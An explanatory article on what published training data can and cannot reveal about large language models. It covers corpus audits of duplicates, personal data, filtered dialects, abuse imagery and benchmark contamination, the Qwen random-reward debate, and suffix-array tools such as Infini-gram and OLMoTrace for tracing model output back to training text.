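# Open training data as a way to understand large AI models, and its limits

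## What a model is made of and what opening its training data means

Open training data means publishing the text, images and other material that an artificial intelligence model learned from, so that people outside the developer can search it, study it and train other models with it. A few universities, nonprofit institutes and companies do this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but most developers, including those with the strongest models, do not. Supporters expect published data to show why a model behaves as it does.

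### How data become parameters

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters, or weights. The model's design, called its architecture, determines how many parameters there are and where each one enters the calculation. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 61 layers and about 379 billion parameters. The file that holds them is 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter.

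To arrive at those numbers, developers settle on an architecture and fill it with random starting values, at which point the model outputs gibberish. They also assemble training data and write training code, which feeds the data to the model in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the code compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo", and after the first five words the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The code then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over the batch, and moves each parameter a little in the direction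 that lowers it. Afterwards "Oslo" might get 0.21, for a loss of 1.56. In its simplest form the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θₜ is the full list of parameters after t steps, Bₜ is the current batch of text, L is the average loss on it, ∇L is the list of slopes (one for each parameter), and η is the learning rate, a step size that the developers set.

The code repeats this step many times. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used saved copies of one model, Olmo 3, from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of its first training stage. Each of the model's parameters therefore starts as a random number and receives more than a million small corrections, each of which depends on the values of all the other parameters at that moment. Different starting values, or the same text in a different order, would give different final numbers. Post-training, the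 later stages that shape the model into an assistant, adjusts the parameters further using example conversations and rewards for successful answers, again without anyone setting a parameter by hand.

In ordinary software, a programmer might write a line of source code that charges a fee to any account with a negative balance. Another programmer can read the line, change it and know what will happen. Nobody can read a rule like this from a single model parameter, such as a value of 0.0173 in the fortieth layer.

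Some people treat training data as a model's source code. Pappacoda's *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (2025) compares training data to source code, a neural network to a compiler (the tool that translates source code into a program), and the resulting model to the resulting program. The comparison works well for rebuilding, since nobody can regenerate a model without its data. It is much weaker for reading, because whoever wrote a web page about Norway was not giving instructions to a model, and the page's effect on the parameters mixes with the effects of billions of others. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the comparison for similar reasons. People program the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and anyone can read its source and reliably rebuild it, whereas even a language model's creators struggle to repeat their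 own training run.

### Degrees of access

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run it and train it further, but its developers may still keep the training data private. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus* that developers of open-weight models often disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens. This can make experiments hard to interpret, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3*. When researchers trained open-weight models further with rewards for correct answers, meaningless rewards sometimes worked as well as real ones. Ettinger and colleagues think a likely cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in the earlier training data. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not have access to that data.

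Developers can give different degrees of access to training data. The most limited is a dataset summary, which describes the data in prose or tables. If the developer is candid, a summary can tell readers which languages and kinds of source were used and when collection stopped, but readers cannot use it to check these claims. Yacine Jernite notes in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023) that even a candid summary can convey only so much about a corpus of millions or trillions of items. He also traces how thin such summaries became. Google released everything needed to rebuild the data for its T5 models in 2019, but in 2023 it described the data for PaLM 2 in one sentence.

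A searchable index lets outsiders look for particular text in a training corpus without the developer handing over the whole corpus. An author can check for her novel, or a journalist for a conspiracy theory. Jernite's example is the search tool for ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM model. The tool returns snippets with sensitive details blacked out. But the interface limits the questions outsiders can ask. Finding out what share of the corpus is medical, or how many near-copies of a page it holds, generally requires the files.

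With the full data, outsiders can run any count or classifier on it. They can also remove a category of text and train a new model on the rest. Some developers host the files. Others publish scripts that collect and process the data again. This avoids redistributing other people's work, but outsiders must do a lot of computing, and some links may no longer work. Retraining is expensive in either case. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates, so most outside experiments use much smaller models.

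The fullest access also includes the order of the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Outsiders can then see which text was used between two checkpoints and test what changed, or restart training from a checkpoint with different text. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines when, during training, a model's internal activity starts to predict activity in one side of the human brain better than in the other. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model of its size with enough checkpoints. They compared ten, from 1 billion tokens of training to about 4 trillion, to follow a change that the final weights alone could not have shown.

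### The dispute over the name "open source"

Since at least 2024, people have disagreed about how much of this a developer must publish to call a model "open source". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to release the parameters and the code for processing data and training. They don't always have to release the data, but as BigDATAwire (2024) reported, they must give "sufficiently detailed information" about it for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". According to the initiative's answers to questions about the definition, data that a developer may lawfully reshare "must be shared"; for public or purchasable data, the developer must say where to get it; and for data that nobody may pass on, such as patient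 records, a detailed description is enough.

The Open Source Initiative had two reasons for not requiring developers to publish training data. The first is that open source software must come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and people who adapt a model usually start from its parameters and seldom retrain it from scratch. The second is a legal problem raised by a contributor to the initiative's forum: copyright exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore let developers copy protected works for training but do not let them republish those works. A rule requiring publication would therefore prevent open source developers from using material that their closed competitors may use.

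Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, counted at least 20 organisations behind the definition, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, but also noted growing discontent. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the definition requires too little disclosure of training data to ensure that the public can reproduce a system. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) gave the foundation's preliminary view that training data, like software, should respect users' freedom to run, study, change and share. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a debate among the volunteers who run the operating system project over a similar rule, under which a model without its original training data would not count as free software. The rule's proposer later withdrew it.

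In the forum thread *Training data access*, one defender of the definition also warned that requiring open data would leave few open source models beyond toys and research pieces. That now looks too pessimistic, given the models described below. But it was partly right, because the warning concerned data in which every item has a free licence, and a free licence on a compilation of web pages does not extend to the individual pages.

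The dispute matters less for understanding models than its intensity suggests. The Open Source Initiative's first argument is about modifying a model. The Initiative wrote in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* that training data are valuable for studying one, particularly for finding learned biases. A developer on its forum said he would want the weights to use or modify a model, and would start to care about the data if he wanted to understand it, but he expected a good description of the data to teach him more than the raw files.

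### Models with published data in late 2026

Four model families stand out for publishing their training data or the means to rebuild it. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Marin is a public research project, and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes its latest model, Snowball. K2-Horizon belongs to the LLM360 series and succeeds *K2-V2* (2025).

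| Family | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | the data in their final mix, the larger pools behind them, all checkpoints |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | scripts that rebuild the data, checkpoints |
| Marin Snowball | 67 billion | 10 trillion | data, code and a record of experiments |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion (six models) | 5 to 22 trillion | 21.6 terabytes of data, 380 checkpoints, training logs |

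Nvidia publishes part of the data for its Nemotron models. Even the fullest releases have limits. The K2-Horizon team publishes its pretraining data, but for the later stages it offers pipelines for regenerating the data. About 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that software generated or rewrote them, so a reader who traces a sentence to that corpus may find another model's output.

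These models mostly trail the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models held the top four places on one widely used index on 1 September, and open-weight models held the next four. It cites an estimate that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. None of the sixteen notable open releases it reviewed came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year and weaknesses on key tasks.

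Among open-data models, K2-Horizon comes closest to the leading models. Its developers report that the 375-billion-parameter model ranks first or second on most coding and agentic tests (tests of multi-step work with software tools) against four open-weight models of about the same date, including Nemotron 3 Ultra. On one test of tool use, it beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, and scored close to GPT-5.6 Luna, another closed OpenAI model. It lags on expert-level science. Researchers can therefore study open-data models that are not far behind the leaders in some kinds of work, though their findings may not apply to closed models.

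### Three claims, and four things "understand" can mean

Ai2 is the most prominent proponent of the view that access to training data explains a model's behaviour. In an interview for Nicoud's *Trustworthy AI*, its research director Hanna Hajishirzi suggested that developers could explain an answer by pointing to patterns in the training data, and that this would build public trust, but conceded that "we're not there yet". In November 2026 Ai2 wrote that its releases had already let independent researchers uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge.

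The opposing claim is that large models with custom designs can't be explained, whatever their developers publish. The Open Source Initiative agrees with much of this, saying that large language models develop behaviour in ways that are often "unpredictable and inexplicable". Custom architecture makes explanation harder because a method that works on one model may need rebuilding for the next. For example, K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model has a new kind of attention (the component that relates tokens to one another), and Apertus has its own activation function (a formula inside each layer). But this opacity doesn't settle what developers should publish. A participant in the initiative's forum called the weights an opaque binary for a specific architecture, and concluded from this that developers must release the whole dataset.

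The remaining claim, which some developers give as a reason for secrecy, is that openness helps attackers. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) raises this concern about Apertus, because criminals can use the same capabilities that help defenders against cyberattacks. But a criminal who wants to run Apertus needs its weights, not its training data. People on both sides tend to skip the narrower question of how much releasing the data adds to the danger.

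The first two claims are hard to compare because "understand" covers several things. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, knowing what went in could mean knowing that the training data contain 3,000 pages about the drug and that 40 of them give a wrong dose. Finding a source for the output means locating a page that contains the chatbot's sentence. Knowing what caused the behaviour requires more evidence, because the model might have made the same mistake without that page, either from the other 39 or by confusing the drug with one that has a similar name. Testing this requires training a model without the suspect text, or finding a trustworthy estimate of what would happen. Predicting new behaviour means working out in advance what the model will say about a drug nobody has asked it about yet.

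A summary gives a rough idea of what the training data contains, and researchers can often use an index to find the source of something a model says. Evidence of what caused an answer usually requires the full data and some retraining. No degree of access is enough by itself to predict what a model will do next, even if a researcher can find a source for every sentence in one of its answers. Ettinger and colleagues' claim that users can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to its training data is about sources. Hajishirzi's hope of explaining why a model gives an answer is about causes, and the initiative's word "unpredictable" refers to new behaviour.

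## Audits: reading what is in the data

The most direct use of published training data is to find out what they contain. Researchers call this a corpus audit. Audits are useful even when a developer is fairly open, because few developers describe their data in detail. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. Only two releases gave an adequate breakdown of the languages in the data, and none fully accounted for the overlap between training data and test questions. For fourteen of the releases, the developers had published the data or enough information to rebuild them, but none of those fourteen gave an adequate language breakdown.

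### The arithmetic of scale

A modern training corpus is too large for anyone to read. A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, somewhat smaller than Olmo 3's, holds about 3.45 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 26,000 years to finish it.

Auditors can read a random sample instead, and for common material this works well. If 5% of documents are advertisements, a sample of 10,000 will usually put the share between 4.6% and 5.4%. But suppose that one document in ten million is a leaked medical record. If p is the share of such documents, the chance that a sample of n documents includes at least one is

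1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one document in ten million contains a medical record, a corpus of a billion documents would hold about a hundred such documents, but a random sample of 10,000 would miss them all about 999 times in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have to read about 3/p randomly chosen documents, where p is the fraction that contain medical records. Here that is 30 million documents.

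To find rare material, auditors run software over every document and read only what it flags. Reading a sample of the flagged documents shows how often the software raises false alarms. Estimating how much it misses is much harder, because the missed documents are among billions that nobody reads.

### Counting everything

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling about 35 terabytes. To find duplicates, their software computed a hash, or short fingerprint, of each document's text and looked for hashes that occurred more than once. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. The researchers also plotted document lengths, where a spike often means that a machine produced the text. In a corpus called The Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly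 8,194 characters long; they came from a collection of mathematics problems that someone had cut to that length.

For personal data, the researchers searched for strings that looked like email addresses or phone numbers, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimated that mC4-en, the largest corpus, contained 201 million email addresses, and 92 of the 100 matches they checked were real. The phone number search was less accurate, and in a corpus of image captions only 7 of 100 matches were phone numbers.

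Toxic language is even harder to count, because toxicity is a vague concept and an audit's figure for it depends heavily on the tool. A classifier (a small model trained to sort documents) flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, while a list of toxic terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%, so the two methods must differ about a hundredfold on at least one corpus.

### Whose text the filters removed

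An audit can also look for what is missing. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, which Google built from an April 2019 copy of the web to train its T5 models. One of Google's filters discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that filter and compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, but these held a fifth of the text, probably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word.

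Much of the removed text was harmless. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also estimated each document's dialect with a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The exact rates are uncertain, because a model built on tweets may mistake crude or informal writing for a minority dialect. Still, the estimated removal rate for African American English was almost seven times that for White-aligned English, and 97.8% of what remained was White-aligned English.

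Dodge and colleagues could not have found any of this from the finished corpus alone. They needed the pages as they were before filtering, so it matters that Ai2 publishes the larger pools behind Olmo 3's final mix. More recent studies address similar questions about other varieties of language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British English in six corpora, and *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses token statistics from samples to examine terabyte-scale Chinese corpora.

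### Matching against lists of known material

Illegal images are a real example of the rare-document problem. In 2022 the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web with their captions. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. People had suspected for some time that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material, but researchers cannot legally search for such images.

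In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's dataset for child sexual abuse images without viewing any. He described the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION had scored every image for how likely it was to be explicit. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images that resembled the confirmed ones in content and sent those to PhotoDNA too. He also ran a classifier to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

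About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so developers may have trained on images that auditors can no longer retrieve. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its links and images with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, together with Thiel's, and removed 2,236 links. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had a 0.4% chance of including one. LAION overstated this result when it called 2,236 a strict upper bound and said that it refuted claims of many thousands. The comparison could find only images that someone had already catalogued, and it relied on exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone alters a single pixel. LAION's statement that many of the 2,236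 links no longer worked is better supported.

If LAION had removed only the links to illegal images, anyone who still had the old list could have found those links by comparing it with the new one. LAION removed about 65 million other suspicious links at the same time, which makes the illegal ones harder to identify.

Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its list. He told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies that make them can check.

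### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool followed LAION-5B in 2023, with 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. Its creators warned in their documentation that it was "highly likely" to include sensitive data, and they supplied software to blur faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much sensitive data it contained. The researchers tried to download a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, but a fifth of the links no longer worked.

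To count résumés, the researchers used software to read the text inside the images and search it for words such as "curriculum vitae". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers looked through these and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of them, they found a real person online who matched the résumé on at least three details, such as employer and graduation year. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000 such résumés, or between 136,000 and 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. These figures are probably too low, because the search used English words and the researchers excluded anyone without a public profile. They also found passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates, and estimated that the face-blurring software had missed at least 100 million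 faces.

Hong and colleagues wanted these figures for a legal argument. European data protection law covers personal information even when it is public, while California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. Lawyers can't apply either rule to a phrase like "highly likely". If they have an actual résumé, they can ask who posted it and whether that person agreed to this use, and for some legal questions one such document is enough.

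### Test questions in the training data

If a model was trained on a test's questions, its score is a poor measure of its ability. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions of 82 tests. They didn't find 67 of the tests, but one corpus, RedPajama, contained more than half the questions of eight others. Such searches look for the same wording, so they miss rephrased questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for rephrased test questions. They converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out the passages closest to each test question. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the problem in the passage would be enough to solve the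 test question. By this standard, the data held at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The filters that developers commonly use to remove test questions caught at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

These figures are less serious than they sound. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will include. The judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs the researchers had marked as different. Each question has at least 100 candidates, so that error rate alone would flag almost every question, and the results depend heavily on a second check by a stronger model.

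To measure how rephrased test questions in training data affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues rephrased half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and trained models on the rephrased versions at a realistic rate of 4 items in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows how much rephrased questions could inflate a score, but not how much they inflated Olmo 3's.

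Their plainest finding is that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported results, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. Ettinger and colleagues had built a tool to remove test questions, but they focused it on mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected text. They did so because of evidence that models memorise most near the end of training. Nobody outside Ai2 could have found the error if the data had been private. Ai2 has since fixed it.

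### Qwen and the random rewards

Meaningless rewards can work almost as well as real ones in post-training, a puzzling result seen mainly in Alibaba's Qwen models, which have open weights and private training data. In this form of post-training, the model attempts a problem several times, and the training code makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025 researchers assigned the rewards at random for one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it still improved. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that the training hardly depends on rewarding the right answers.

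Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They couldn't search its training data, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and often then gave the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases. On a test released after Qwen, Qwen's rate fell to zero.

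They also proposed a mechanism by which random rewards would strengthen memorised answers in particular. The training method compares each token's new probability with its old one and ignores changes beyond 20% in either direction. When rewards are random, this limit on average pushes a token's probability back up if it has fallen below the lower limit, and back down if it has risen above the upper one. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, it can only be pushed up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed either way. A model gives high probability to text it has memorised, so memorised answers would tend to get only the upward push.

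Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, but random rewards did not.

This is good evidence that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole gain, which others dispute. *Checking the Checkers* notes the objection that the side effect of the 20% limit is too small to matter, as well as reports of similar gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were clean because they did not come from any source that Qwen's developers list, but such a list can't rule out copies elsewhere on the web. Both sides were guessing what was in Qwen's training data, which Alibaba could have searched quickly.

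Researchers who work with open data can better check whether a model was trained on test questions. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with random rewards as a check and saw no gains, which they took as a sign that they had removed the test questions from its training data. Others can test this by searching the data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for other tests.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2. One came from the end of its main pretraining stage, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same set of answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With another set of answers, the later checkpoint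 gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

Contamination in the usual sense, where a model memorises answers, can't fully explain gains on new problems. The later checkpoint was trained on only about 0.1% more text, but that text came from a curated mix that included material aimed at particular tasks. Mao and colleagues think the model by then had unused skills that even random training could bring out. Similar problems in the mid-training data might have supplied those skills, much as rephrased questions raised scores on MuSR. Nobody outside Alibaba can look for such a turning point in Qwen, because that requires the intermediate checkpoints and a record of the training data used between them.

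### From contents to effects

An audit can show what a corpus contains, including any illegal material or test questions, and what its filters removed, but not how any of this affected a model. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to a model derived from T5, and it tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% of those near "Arab". The model's bias is consistent with this difference, but the model had also learned from other material, and Dodge and colleagues say that they have not shown a causal link. They also predict that a model trained on C4 will do poorly with the dialects C4's filter removed, which is plausible but which they did not test.

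The LAION case has the same gap. Versions of Stable Diffusion can generate images of child abuse. Before Thiel's report, according to Fortune (2023), researchers thought that such models did this by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thiel showed that the dataset also contained abuse images, which suggests that the models could have learned from those directly. But the dataset contained plenty of pornography and ordinary photographs of children too, so counting the abuse images can't show whether the model would have had the same ability without them.

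## Searching and counting the training text

Auditors start from the data, but researchers can also start from a model's output and search its training text for the same words. They can also count how often a phrase occurs in that text and compare the count with the model's behavior. Both methods involve searching trillions of tokens, and reading the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow.

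### How a suffix array works

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made such searches fast with a suffix array, a kind of index that programmers have long used on smaller texts. Take a corpus of nine words, numbered from 0 to 8: "the cat sat on the mat the cat ran". A suffix is everything from one word to the end of the text, so this corpus has nine suffixes. Sorted alphabetically, they are:

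| Place in sorted list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | cat ran |
| 2 | 1 | cat sat on the mat the cat ran |
| 3 | 5 | mat the cat ran |
| 4 | 3 | on the mat the cat ran |
| 5 | 8 | ran |
| 6 | 2 | sat on the mat the cat ran |
| 7 | 6 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 0 | the cat sat on the mat the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the mat the cat ran |

The suffix array is the middle column: 7, 1, 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, 0, 4. The computer stores only these numbers and the text itself. Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. "The cat" begins the suffixes in places 7 and 8, so it occurs twice, at words 6 and 0. To find those suffixes, the software checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle suffix alphabetically, discards the other half of the list, and repeats this on what remains. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and searching 4.6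 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

Infini-gram applies this to tokens, using two bytes for each token and five for its entry in the array. At seven bytes per token, the index for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama takes about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built the index in two days on one machine, and it counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token phrase in the same corpus would take 28 terabytes and would not give counts for longer phrases.

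### From an answer to matching documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to show users of Ai2's chatbot which parts of an answer occur word for word in the training data. For the model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the index covers the data from every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The software first finds matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It ignores spans that run past the end of a sentence or line, or that start or stop in the middle of a word. It keeps only maximal spans, which don't lie inside a longer match. An answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 possible spans, so testing each one would be slow. Suppose a model writes "the cat sat down" and the software searches for this phrase in the toy corpus. The phrase isn't there, but the search ends between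 "the cat ran" and "the cat sat on the mat the cat ran" in the sorted list. The longest match must be the start of one of these two neighbours, and here it is "the cat sat". The software therefore needs only one search from each starting position in the answer.

Most matching spans are everyday phrases that would clutter the screen, so OLMoTrace filters them. For each span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the smallest products. Liu and colleagues call this product the span unigram probability. It gets smaller as a span gets longer or its words get rarer. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so OLMoTrace keeps 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.

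The software then retrieves up to ten passages for each span, picking at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight and merges passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question combined with the model's answer.

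In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the passages took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with no graphics processors.

The documents it shows are often only loosely related to the answer. An expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for all five. Liu and colleagues then adjusted their settings using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, after checking that these broadly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73). With the final settings, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for all five. It rated 55% of the top five documents as relevant (a score of 2 or 3) and the other 45% as too general or off topic.

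Liu and colleagues suggest three uses. The first is fact-checking. OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a user can open a training document with the same words and usually follow its link to the original web page. The second is checking whether a creative phrase is new. In a Tolkien-style story, the words "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The third is tracing mathematical skill. OLMo solved a 2024 mathematics competition problem, and one step of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in its post-training data.

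They also warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer or as a citation that supports it. A page can contain the same sentence as the model's answer and be wrong. The model might also have written that sentence without training on the ten documents shown, because many other pages state the same fact, often in other words. The mathematics example is more suggestive, because the model may have recalled the 210 instead of calculating it, but the match does not explain how the model chose that step or combined it with the others.

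Liu and colleagues matched words because methods that estimate a document's effect more directly, such as influence functions, take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace also makes personal details, copyrighted text and abusive material in the data easier to find.

### What counting predicts

Counts can give a prediction for a model's output, which can then be compared with what the model does. Take a string of tokens, find every place where it occurs in the training data, and note which token comes next. The share of each next token is the string's empirical next-token distribution:

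p(x | c) = count(c followed by x) / count(c)

where c is the string and x a possible next token. In the toy corpus, "the" occurs three times, followed twice by "cat" and once by "mat", so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

Pretraining pushes a model towards these shares. Suppose "The capital of Norway is" occurs 1,000 times in the data, followed by "Oslo" 900 times, "the" 60 times and "a" 40 times. If the model gives these tokens probabilities q(Oslo), q(the) and q(a), its average loss over the 1,000 places is

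−0.90 ln q(Oslo) − 0.06 ln q(the) − 0.04 ln q(a)

A model that gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 has an average loss of 0.392. A more confident model that gives "Oslo" 0.99 and the others 0.005 each does slightly better in 900 places and much worse in the other 100, and its average loss is 0.539. In general, the average loss for a string equals

H(p) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where H(p), the entropy, measures how varied the next tokens are in the data and does not depend on the model. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. No set of probabilities can therefore have a lower training loss than the shares in the data.

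Real models only come close. Suppose a model gives "Oslo" 0.80, "the" 0.10, "a" 0.05 and "Bergen" 0.05, although "Bergen" never follows this string in the data. To measure the gap, researchers use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.10

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model uses the same parameters for every string and can't adjust them for one string alone. It is also desirable, because a model that only reproduced these shares would have nothing to output after a string that never occurs in its data.

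### How closely models match the counts

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured this distance for the Pythia models, research models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with public checkpoints and public training data (The Pile). Izzo drew about 84,000 strings of 1 to 64 tokens, spread across lengths and frequencies, because a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of strings that occur only once.

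For 20% of these strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. The sample contains far more common strings than ordinary text does, so this doesn't mean that counts explain 20% of what a model writes. The frequent strings with the best match were mostly boilerplate. One of them, the line break and "A:" that introduce an answer in question-and-answer pages, occurs over 7 million times and almost always continues the same way.

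A long tail of strings also had large gaps, some close to the maximum of 1. The match generally improved with more training and in larger models, though the improvement with size was not steady up to the largest. Pythia's developers had set the starting values of the two largest models incorrectly, so those two are poor evidence about the effect of model size.

Izzo traced much of the tail of large gaps to sampling noise in the counts. Among the tenth of strings with the largest gaps, the median string occurs twice in the corpus, compared with 3,573 times for the median string in the whole sample. For example, "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the counts give its one recorded continuation a probability of 100%. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many continuations, which is a better prediction for new text.

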